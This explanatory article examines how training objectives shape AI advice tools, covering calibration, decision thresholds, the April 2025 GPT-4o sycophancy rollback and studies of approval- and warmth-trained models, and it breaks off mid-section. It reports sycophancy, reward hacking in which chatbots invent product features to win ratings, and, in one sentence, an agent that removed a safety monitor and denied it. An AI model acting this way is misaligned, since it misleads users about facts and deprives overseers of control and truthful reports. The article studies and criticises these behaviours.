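# What AI Decision-Support Tools Are Trained For and How They Handle Uncertainty

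## Objectives, confidence and evidence: the basic ideas

An AI decision-support tool is a system whose output informs a person's or institution's decision. Doctors, forecasters and researchers use such tools, as do people asking about a rash or their taxes. Many of the tools now run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. How far anyone can rely on the output depends partly on the training objective, the quantity that training pushed the model to increase or reduce. It also depends on whether the answer shows what is uncertain.

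A county engineer must decide by evening whether to close a road bridge. An inspection report from March describes fatigue cracks in two girders, but a June report by a different firm rates the same girders sound. A load test, which measures how far the deck sags under lorries of known weight, would help greatly in settling the question, but nobody has run one. The engineer pastes both reports into a tool, adds that a closure looks like an overreaction, and asks what to do.

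The tool might agree with the engineer, replying that their instinct is right, that the June report is the more recent, and that the bridge should stay open. Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of truth or good advice. The tool might instead give only a verdict, "close the bridge". Or it might give an itemised estimate, stating that there is roughly a 30% chance that the girders cannot carry full traffic, that the two reports contradict each other about the cracks, that there is no load test, and that whether 30% justifies a closure depends on consequences nobody has stated.

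The contradiction between the reports is an evidence conflict, meaning that some sources support a claim and others oppose it. The missing load test is an evidence gap, meaning information that the question needs and the sources lack. Abstention means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. The itemised estimate abstains only on whether to close and answers the rest. The flat verdict may well be correct, but it gives the engineer no way to tell this evening whether it is.

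### Where a model gets its objective

The replies a model tends to produce depend a good deal on its training, which happens in stages. In pretraining, a network reads a very large amount of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about failed training runs, describes the result as a predictor and not yet an assistant. Asked for the capital of France, the model may continue with a question about the capital of Germany, because quiz questions often appear together.

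*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses the term "post-training" for everything after that. Developers usually begin by showing the model good answers and training it to reproduce them. Next, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer people would prefer. They then train the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In the last stage, the model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result or code with tests to pass, and earns a reward when the check succeeds.

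In the bridge example, the agreeable reply gets a higher reward if raters like to hear that they are right. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 went wrong in this way. Under a checkable reward, only the final "close" or "keep open" counts, so the flat verdict is not penalised for leaving out doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that such a reward gives a lucky guess the same score as a well-founded answer, and an abstention the same score as a mistake. Neither kind of reward directly credits the extra sentences in the itemised estimate, though some raters may value them.

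### Why a proxy and its goal come apart

The county wants good advice about bridges. Training cannot measure that directly, so it uses a proxy, a measurable stand-in. For example, a thumbs-up can stand in for real help, or a match with an answer key for sound judgement. Most proxies are decent guides to the quality of the answers a model ordinarily gives, but they can become less reliable when training searches hard for whatever scores highest.

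*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the simplest account of this. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise. Picking the top-scoring answer then selects partly for quality and partly for noise, in proportion to how much each varies. If both follow a bell curve and vary equally, then on average half of a high-scoring answer's advantage reflects better quality. Selection still raises true quality, but by less than it raises the score.

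Their experiment had a worse result than that, because the true score eventually fell while the proxy score kept rising. A large reward model stood in for the human raters, so the true score was known, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on its judgements to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model's answers against these proxies. When they did this by generating many answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest, the true score followed the curve *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* measures how far the selected answers had moved from the original model's typical answers, and α and β are fitted constants. The curve rises to a peak at *d* = α/(2β) and then falls. Simple bell-curve noise cannot produce this fall.

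*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how optimising against a reward model can favour a bad answer. A model gives one of three answers. Two are common, at 49% each, with true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has a true acceptability of only 0.4, but it has an irrelevant feature that the reward model scores highly. The reward model ranks the better of the two common answers higher, so it works when tested on ordinary output. But strong optimisation shifts the model's probability onto the rare bad answer, because that answer has the highest reward. In the bridge case, the irrelevant feature could be a reassuring tone.

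More ratings improve a model, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as the square root of either the distance the model may move from its starting point or the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which can raise the achievable improvement by about 40%. Their formula also implies that training should stop once the distance roughly matches the logarithm.

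Scoring answers with a program instead of a learned judge stops a model from raising its score through flattery, but the score is still a proxy for the real goal. In one of Verma's runs, which trained a model to answer questions by searching, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of a tool's answers that are right. Because it describes only the tool's overall record, an engineer assessing a particular bridge tonight needs a confidence figure for that case. Confidence figures can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. About 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence should be correct. Discrimination is the ability to rank more likely cases above less likely ones. Its usual measure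 is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for identifying wrong answers. The table compares it with two other hypothetical models. All three answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

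| Tool | How it states confidence | Average stated confidence | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 70% every time | 70% | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Inflated | 99% on the 70 right answers, 95% on the 30 wrong ones | 98% | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Graded | 90% on 50 questions (45 right), 50% on the other 50 (25 right) | 70% | 0.74 | 0.17 |

The inflated tool is the worst for a user who takes its numbers at face value, but someone who had studied its record could correct for this by reading 95% as "probably wrong". Relabelling can't fix the constant tool because, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains, AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so stretching or shrinking the scale leaves it unchanged.

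Real systems show similar splits. When Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on checkable answers alone, its accuracy on questions that require combining several documents rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. The AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.54 to 0.50, so its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick open geometry conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, state a chance for each, and then attempt 87 of them. Those chances had an AUROC of 0.714, which made them usable for ranking the conjectures by how likely the model was to settle them.

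*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared the calibration of two models on answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. In the condition the paper calls "clean", Claude Fable 5 averaged 94.5% stated confidence and was right 94.8% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 98.5% and was right 82.9% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was less well calibrated in the next confidence band down, where it stated about 86% confidence and was right 65% of the time, though that band held only 20 answers.

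The table's last column gives the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. A tool that states 0.9 scores 0.1² = 0.01 if it is right and 0.9² = 0.81 if it is wrong, while one that states 0.6 scores 0.16 or 0.36. The more confident tool therefore scores only 0.15 better when both are right, but 0.45 worse when both are wrong.

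A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. The Brier score is proper. If the true chance of an event is *p* and the tool states *q*, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term does not depend on *q*, and the first is zero only when *q* = *p*. Without the squaring, the rule would not be proper, because a tool that estimated a 70% chance would get its best expected score by stating 100%.

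Properness also explains why a language model's probabilities are often most trustworthy before it is trained to be helpful. Pretraining scores predictions with the logarithmic loss, another proper rule. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a model that put 70% on answers that were right 60% of the time could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from them, and that long training should make such an easy improvement. They measured a model's confidence by the spread of its repeated answers. Pretrained models that answered directly were nearly all well calibrated, while many post-trained ones were overconfident.

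Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested one 8-billion-parameter model on 22,267 factual questions after each of its training stages. They counted the wrong answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.95, measured by the probabilities it assigned to its own words. The model gave 63 such answers after pretraining, 258 after imitation, 621 after preference training and 852 after training on checkable answers. Part of that rise is expected, because the model also gave many more right answers at high confidence. But the share of these high-confidence answers that were wrong rose from about 4%, roughly what 95% confidence allows, to over 13%.

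These studies measure confidence in different places, but an engineer reading a reply sees only the words. Published figures are little help. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### From a probability to a decision

Suppose the 30% is well calibrated. It still does not tell the engineer what to do, because the two possible errors differ in cost. Closing a sound bridge is a false alarm: detours, late ambulances, angry shopkeepers. Leaving an unsafe bridge open is a miss. Write *F* for the cost of a false alarm, *M* for the cost of a miss and *p* for the probability that the bridge is unsafe. Closing it goes wrong with probability 1 − *p*, for an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Leaving it open has an expected cost of *pM*. Closing is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, which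 rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, above which acting has a lower expected loss than not acting. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even probability is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. At 30%, the engineer should close the bridge, because closing it has an expected loss of 0.7*F* and leaving it open has an expected loss of 2.7*F*. If the two errors are equally bad, the break-even probability is 50%, and the engineer should leave the bridge open at 30%. Medicine has long used this idea; *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to papers from 1959 and 1980.

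A yes-or-no verdict therefore always assumes some ratio between the harms of the two kinds of error, even if nobody chose it, and in emergency triage that ratio can decide who goes to hospital. Calibration also matters most near the break-even point. If a bridge should be closed when the probability that it is unsafe exceeds 10%, a tool that gives 99% instead of 95% doesn't change the decision, but one that gives 6% instead of 20% leaves open a bridge that should be closed.

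The formula compares only two actions. A load test tomorrow morning, with lorries banned overnight, might be better than either, but the engineer will think of it only if the reply mentions the gap in the evidence. The 30% figure on its own does not show whether it rests on a thorough inspection with an ambiguous result or on two contradictory reports.

One outcome also can't settle whether the choice was good. Helzner (2026) argues in *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty* that good decisions sometimes turn out badly and bad ones sometimes turn out well. Even if the closed bridge proves sound, closing it was still right given the 30% probability and the nine-to-one ratio.

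Language models do not reliably choose the action that their own probability estimates support. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models on cases from 20 datasets, with the costs of both kinds of error stated. When the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted the probability stated in the same reply. Their probabilities also changed when the costs were added, although the evidence was the same. The paper cites evidence that larger models do better.

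The researchers then replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text of the same length in half of the cases. The right response was to report the probability, name the missing cost or costs, and make no decision. Before training, and again without written reasoning, the models correctly identified which costs were present or missing in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training on examples of the right response, five of the six models did so in at least 93% of cases.

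## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: training on user approval

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in the chatbot ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI withdrew the new version within days because it was too eager to please. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post by OpenAI, gave the first explanation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed later that week and described how the company trains and tests its updates. Together, the two posts let readers trace the fault, at least in outline, to a change in the model's training objective.

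### The release and the rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

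Besides flattery, the longer report lists replies that validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. These matter more than compliments to someone making a decision. OpenAI added that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that it had not treated this use as a primary concern.

An update like this combines many small changes that OpenAI first tests separately. During reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model towards highly rated replies, OpenAI combines several reward signals. These measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave). The relative weights of these signals shape the resulting model.

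The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using user feedback and memory from earlier conversations, and fresher training data. It added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes user feedback probably made the shift larger, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

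The two reports differ slightly on whether training on the thumbs data was new. The first describes the data as an ordinary part of how OpenAI trains its models, and the second as an additional signal added in this update. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary that reuses OpenAI's title, was surprised that the company had apparently not trained on the data this way before, despite collecting them for a couple of years. Both descriptions could be true if earlier training used the data less directly, but OpenAI did not explain the difference.

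Before the release, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each candidate model reported that this one felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style. Nobody formally flagged sycophancy, and the release process included no test for it. OpenAI weighed the testers' vague unease against the good test results and user reactions, and released the update. It later called that the wrong decision.

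The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. It measured side-by-side preferences, usage, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward signal was based on those same ratings. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its advice has improved. The testers' impressions were the only evidence in the report that was both independent of user feedback and unfavorable to the update.

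In February 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported that OpenAI's expanded Model Spec already asked for a "firm sounding board" rather than a model that hands out praise. Two months later, the training rewards produced a model that was close to the opposite.

### How an approval term can reverse a ranking

The county engineer in the earlier example hopes to hear that the bridge can stay open. The model can send either the itemised estimate or the agreeable reply. The primary reward might score the estimate at 0.8 and the agreeable reply at 0.5. A second reward, which predicts whether the user will press thumbs-up, might score them at 0.4 and 0.9. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI's reports give no weights or scores.

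If approval has a share *w* of the total, each reply's total score is (1 − *w*) times its primary score plus *w* times its approval score. With *w* = 0, the itemised estimate scores 0.8 and the agreeable reply scores 0.5. With *w* = 0.4, the itemised estimate scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64, and the agreeable reply scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66. The agreeable reply now wins, although the primary and approval scores of both replies are unchanged. The lead is small, but if it recurs across many similar prompts, training will keep pushing the model towards agreeable replies.

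The itemised estimate leads by 0.3 on the primary reward and trails by 0.5 on approval, so the agreeable reply wins when 0.5*w* > 0.3(1 − *w*), which means *w* > 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5), or 37.5%. This threshold depends on the question. Someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol has little reason to prefer a wrong answer, so the wrong answer's lead on approval might be only 0.05, which would raise the threshold to 0.3/0.35, or about 86%. The same weight can therefore leave the ranking unchanged on factual questions and reverse it on questions where the user hopes for a particular answer. This may partly explain why OpenAI's standard tests looked fine.

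The same arithmetic shows how changes that each pass their own tests can fail when combined. In the table, one change gives approval a 30% share. Another makes the primary reward slightly more lenient, raising its score for the agreeable reply from 0.5 to 0.6.

| Training reward | Itemised estimate | Agreeable reply | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary reward only | 0.80 | 0.50 | Itemised |
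| With 30% approval | 0.68 | 0.62 | Itemised |
| With a more lenient primary reward | 0.80 | 0.60 | Itemised |
| With both changes | 0.68 | 0.69 | Agreeable |

This fits OpenAI's account, in which each change had looked beneficial individually, but doesn't confirm it. The company called its explanation an early assessment, and neither report describes a training run that removed only the thumbs signal. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the sycophancy came from that signal. Experiments that change one thing at a time can at least show whether each suspected cause can produce sycophancy.

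### Experiments that reward approval

Wen and colleagues had described a similar problem the year before, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They found that training on an imperfect reward taught models to exploit the weaknesses of human evaluators and to persuade them even when the answer was wrong. To test whether the reward was responsible, they replaced it with a perfect one, which rewarded only correct answers on a question-answering task and only programs that passed every test on a programming task. Correctness increased, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, the explanations were often unconvincing because the reward had done nothing to improve them, and evaluators marked themselves unsure.

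Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the approval signal more directly. They reasoned that a user who rates advice at the end of a conversation has not yet seen how it turns out, so the rating depends on the user's expectations, which the chatbot has just influenced. The chatbot can get a higher rating either by helping the user reach a better outcome or by making the outcome sound better than it will be.

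In their main experiment, the chatbot advised customers in an online shop. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a choice of three products, each with a price and eight features. Only the chatbot could see the full table of features. Some entries read "not specified", so sometimes the honest answer was that the chatbot did not know. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, chose a product or left without one, and compared the service with that in another conversation. The researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons in each of three settings (the shop, restaurant recommendations and advice on university courses) and trained small Llama models on them.

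They then compared the customers' satisfaction with a measure of how well the customers had done. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought a product that failed the requirement scored −1. A customer whose product met the requirement scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, someone who pays $1,000 for an 8K television when the cheapest one costs $800 scores 0.8. If none of the three televisions has 8K resolution, a customer who is told the truth and buys nothing scores 0, while one who buys a television because the chatbot invented the feature scores −1.

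As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose steadily while the true score fell below zero, meaning the average customer would have been better off leaving the shop. In one example, the trained chatbot told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The pattern also appeared in restaurant recommendations and course advice.

To address this, the researchers delayed the rating. After the simulated customer made a choice, a model simulated the outcome, such as whether the purchase met the requirement, and the customer then rated the service. They called this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Because the simulated outcome does not have to depend on what the chatbot said, a false claim about resolution no longer raises the rating. With this method, satisfaction and the true score rose together, and the true score ended above zero. An online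 study with human participants also found that the method improved both.

The effect extended beyond shopping. Liang and colleagues tested models they had trained only on the shop, using general tests of truthfulness, invented facts, sycophancy and privacy. Training on immediate ratings made the models worse on these tests, while training on hindsight ratings made them better.

Of the experiments discussed here, this one most strongly supports OpenAI's suspicion of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, because approval alone produced the failure without changes to memory or fresher data. But the effect of training on approval is probably smaller in a commercial system. Approval was the whole reward in the shop experiment, whereas OpenAI combined it with signals for correctness and safety. The customers used in training were also simulated and could not look up a television's resolution before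 rating the chatbot.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and proposes, as OpenAI's first remedy, giving heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This helps only if users learn whether the advice was good before they rate it. Someone who buys a television learns that the first evening, but an engineer who keeps a bridge open despite a 30% risk will see nothing go wrong seven times in ten, and will then think well of the tool even if its advice was bad. A simulation can run such a decision many times and average the outcomes, while a real user gives a rating after seeing only one.

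### Training for a warm tone

A change to the model's default personality may also have contributed to the sycophancy, along with the thumbs signal. According to OpenAI's first report, the update adjusted that personality to make it feel more intuitive. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether changing a model's manner could do harm without any reward for approval.

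The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style. They instructed it to use more empathy and validating language but to preserve the meaning and factual accuracy exactly. They then trained five models, including an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. They compared each warm model with its original on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical knowledge, using 500 questions from each test except the conspiracy theory test, which had only 125.

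The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%. Warmth training raised these by an average of 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, higher than the average for any of the four tests, so the averages are safer to use. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a myth that coughing can stop a heart attack, which most models call a hoax but a warm one may describe as fascinating.

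Next, the researchers added a sentence in which the user expressed a feeling, an attitude towards the model or a mistaken belief. The table gives the difference between the warm and the original models' error rates.

| What the user's message added | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| An emotion (average of anger, happiness and sadness) | 8.9 |
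| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The gap was widest when the user was upset or already wrong, when a correction would be most useful but least welcome. Anger or happiness alone made no significant difference.

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether warmth itself caused the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics, apart from the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but after the researchers allowed for length, warmth still added 7.0 points to the error rate. In the most informative check, the researchers trained three models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The changes in error rate ranged from a rise of 3 points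 to a fall of 13. If fine-tuning itself had caused the warm models' errors, the cold models should have become less accurate too.

The training data in this experiment contained no ratings, and the rewritten replies were supposed to keep the same facts. Training on a warmer tone was enough to make the models agree with more false beliefs. The paper suggests two possible reasons. People often soften the truth when they write warmly, so a model may learn to do both together. Or human raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier training, and training on tone strengthens what the model learned then.

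The thumbs data could therefore explain the GPT-4o incident on its own, but it isn't the only possible explanation. Rewarding approval can produce flattery, as can a friendlier default personality, and the April update may have involved both. The experiment's result may not carry over to OpenAI's models, because OpenAI's process is more elaborate than imitation of a few thousand replies and could offset the effect. Messages that combine sadness, a false belief and a factual question may also be uncommon in practice. The experiment measured what the models wrote, not whether such replies lead people to worse decisions.

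### The case for training on satisfaction

Most requests to a chatbot have no correct answer to check the reply against. Nobody can write a program that judges a wedding speech or a letter to a landlord, and a paid rater has to guess, because only the user knows the guests or the history of the dispute. For requests like these, the user's reaction is some of the best evidence of whether the reply was good.

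Users also find faults that tests miss. OpenAI wrote that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and with hundreds of millions of users even rare faults will turn up in the data. In April, the model passed the company's prepared tests, but user feedback was among the signals that led the company to change its mind within two days. The episode is therefore not a good reason for developers to ignore user feedback.

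There is also a principled argument for counting users' judgements of what helps them. If theirs do not count, someone else's must, and the obvious candidate is the developer, which has commercial interests and knows little about any user's life. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* similarly argues that if the company trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would end up judging moral questions very broadly. A model that overrules people for their own good can do harm even when it has the facts right.

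Rewarding correctness alone doesn't produce a good adviser either. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the model trained on perfect rewards gave more right answers with unconvincing explanations. A person who can't follow the reasoning has no good way to tell a right answer from a wrong one, and may sensibly ignore both. Training on approval has the benefit of rewarding clear explanations.

These arguments are strong for whatever the user can judge, but much weaker for what the user came to find out. In the shop experiment, the customer knew the requirement and the chatbot had the product information. The customer's immediate rating was therefore good evidence of whether the chatbot had interpreted the request correctly, but poor evidence of whether the television had 8K resolution. Similarly, the engineer can judge whether a reply is clear and answers the question in time for this evening,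 but asked because they couldn't judge for themselves whether the girders are sound, so they can't rate that claim either.

User approval should therefore have limited weight in training, alongside a separate accuracy signal strong enough to override it. Ibrahim and colleagues propose something similar, either rewarding warmth and accuracy together or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement. They leave open whether either would work. People also press thumbs-down when a correct answer disappoints them, so it may be more useful as a reason for someone to examine the reply than as an automatic penalty.

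### What OpenAI has changed since

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to consider an extra trial phase with volunteers, and to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the update to be subtle. Outsiders can readily check only the promise about announcements. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* a change to GPT-5.5 Instant that mostly made its replies easier to read, with fewer bullet points.

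OpenAI has also revised its written policy, the Model Spec. According to its *Model Release Notes* for August 2026, the revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The guidance on premises addresses the weakness that the warmth experiment measured by adding wrong beliefs to questions.

A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026, when OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency require a model to be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. The model should approach questions objectively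 by default. Users may ask for a particular point of view, but the model should not assume they want one just because they would probably like to hear it.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, quotes a passage of the Spec in which OpenAI warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in the cases they did not anticipate. The passage also warns against the opposite error, in which a model privately decides what someone really wants. OpenAI recommends that the model raise what the user may have overlooked and leave the decision to them. If someone wants to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of regret as their decision.

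Other examples concern what the model knows about the user. In one, a user who said in an earlier conversation that they are a committed Democrat asks about a US Supreme Court decision. The good answer gives the arguments of supporters and critics, while the bad one takes the side the user probably prefers without saying so. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, OpenAI's principle is that users should never have to wonder whether they would have had a better answer without personalisation. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes the model helping someone compare job offers. It may use a preference for predictable hours that the person mentioned earlier if it shows the assumption and lets them correct it.

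OpenAI still lets user approval influence style. The new Spec drops most of its detailed rules on how to write. According to Infobae, the company reasons that style should suit each person, and that users' feedback and context show what suits them. Objectivity remains a firmer default. This division is sensible given what users can and can't judge, but the warmth experiment suggests it will be hard to maintain, because training only for style also reduced accuracy. The risk may be smaller if a model adapts its manner during a conversation instead of through training. When Ibrahim and colleagues only instructed three models to be warm, the accuracy losses were generally smaller and less consistent, though they still reached 14 points in one model when the user stated a wrong belief.

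A more basic doubt is whether the Spec changes what models do. It discouraged sycophancy before the April 2025 update, yet OpenAI trained that update with rewards that encouraged it. thezvi objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. He also points out that silent bias towards a declared Democrat is to be expected from a model trained to get a thumbs-up above all else. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec and says it is exploring new ways to train them on its values. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a week earlier the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

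OpenAI has published tests of its models against all the parts of the Spec that apply to text conversations. The later GPT-5 models tested had compliance rates in the mid-to-high 80 per cent range. Among earlier models, those that reason before answering complied distinctly more often than those that do not, such as GPT-4o, but that gap has largely closed. Because the score averages over many rules, a model could do well on it while still flattering people who ask for personal advice.

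Anthropic, which develops Claude, studied that kind of conversation. Willison quotes its 2026 finding that Claude behaved sycophantically in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, which the company described as exceptions among the subjects it examined. Later events seldom settle questions about spirituality, so ratings given in hindsight would do little to correct a model on that subject.

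## Does agreeable advice lead to worse decisions? Two experiments of 2026

The customers in the shopping experiment made poor purchases because the chatbot invented facts. But much agreeable advice contains nothing false and only takes the user's side. It is less obvious that this leads to worse decisions, since an engineer who reads "your instinct is right" can ignore it. Two large studies from 2026 measured how such advice affects people, and their main results seem to conflict.

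### Surer of being right, less willing to apologise

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often chatbots side with the user. They gave 11 models 11,587 prompts and counted the replies that endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When the prompt described something harmful, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models approved in 47% of the replies that took a clear position.

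Another 2,000 prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with 51% of these posters. The Decoder gives an example from the study in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up commendable and the lack of bins unfortunate. The top human reply explained that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins.

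These rates are rougher than they look. As Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the preprint of the same paper, the models had to answer each Reddit post with one of two verdicts, so a model choosing at random would have sided with about half the posters. On general requests for advice, the researchers dropped every reply without an explicit position, which left a median of 885 replies per model out of 3,027. They found the same pattern when they counted the replies in other ways. They ran the tests between March and August 2025 on models that are now old.

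In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves as the author of one of four Reddit posts and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In a third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour.

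People who got the agreeable replies thought they were more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined quarrels and by 25% in the live chat. They were also less willing to repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. Some participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the quarrel. Half of those who had read agreeable replies apologised or admitted a fault, compared with 75% of those who had read critical ones. Neither the reply's tone, warm or machine-like, nor telling participants that a human had written it made a significant difference to these judgements.

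### Choices that moved closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied a much wider range of decisions. Their 1,510 participants each completed ten of 30 tasks that economists use to study choice, such as estimating a tax bill, dividing money between a savings account and a fund, or deciding how much of $3 to give a stranger. Real money depended on the choice in 24 of the tasks.

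Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger little or a substantial amount. Some then decided straight away. Others first talked for up to four minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or a version the researchers had told to help people feel confident in their leaning.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that favoured the user's leaning than one that didn't, and 62% of the arguments it raised were on the user's side. For the more sycophantic version, the gap was 59 points, and 77% of its arguments were on the user's side.

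If agreement pushes people further in the direction they already favour, people with opposite leanings should end up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore measured the gap between the average choice of people who leaned towards more (for example, more money for the stranger) and that of people who leaned towards less. They expressed it in standard deviations so that they could compare choices made in dollars, hours and percentages. Without a conversation, the gap was 1.03. After a talk with the ordinary chatbot, people leaning towards more chose 0.11 lower and people leaning towards less chose 0.10 higher, which shrank the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. After a talk with the more sycophantic version, the gap was about 1.00, statistically indistinguishable from the gap without a conversation.

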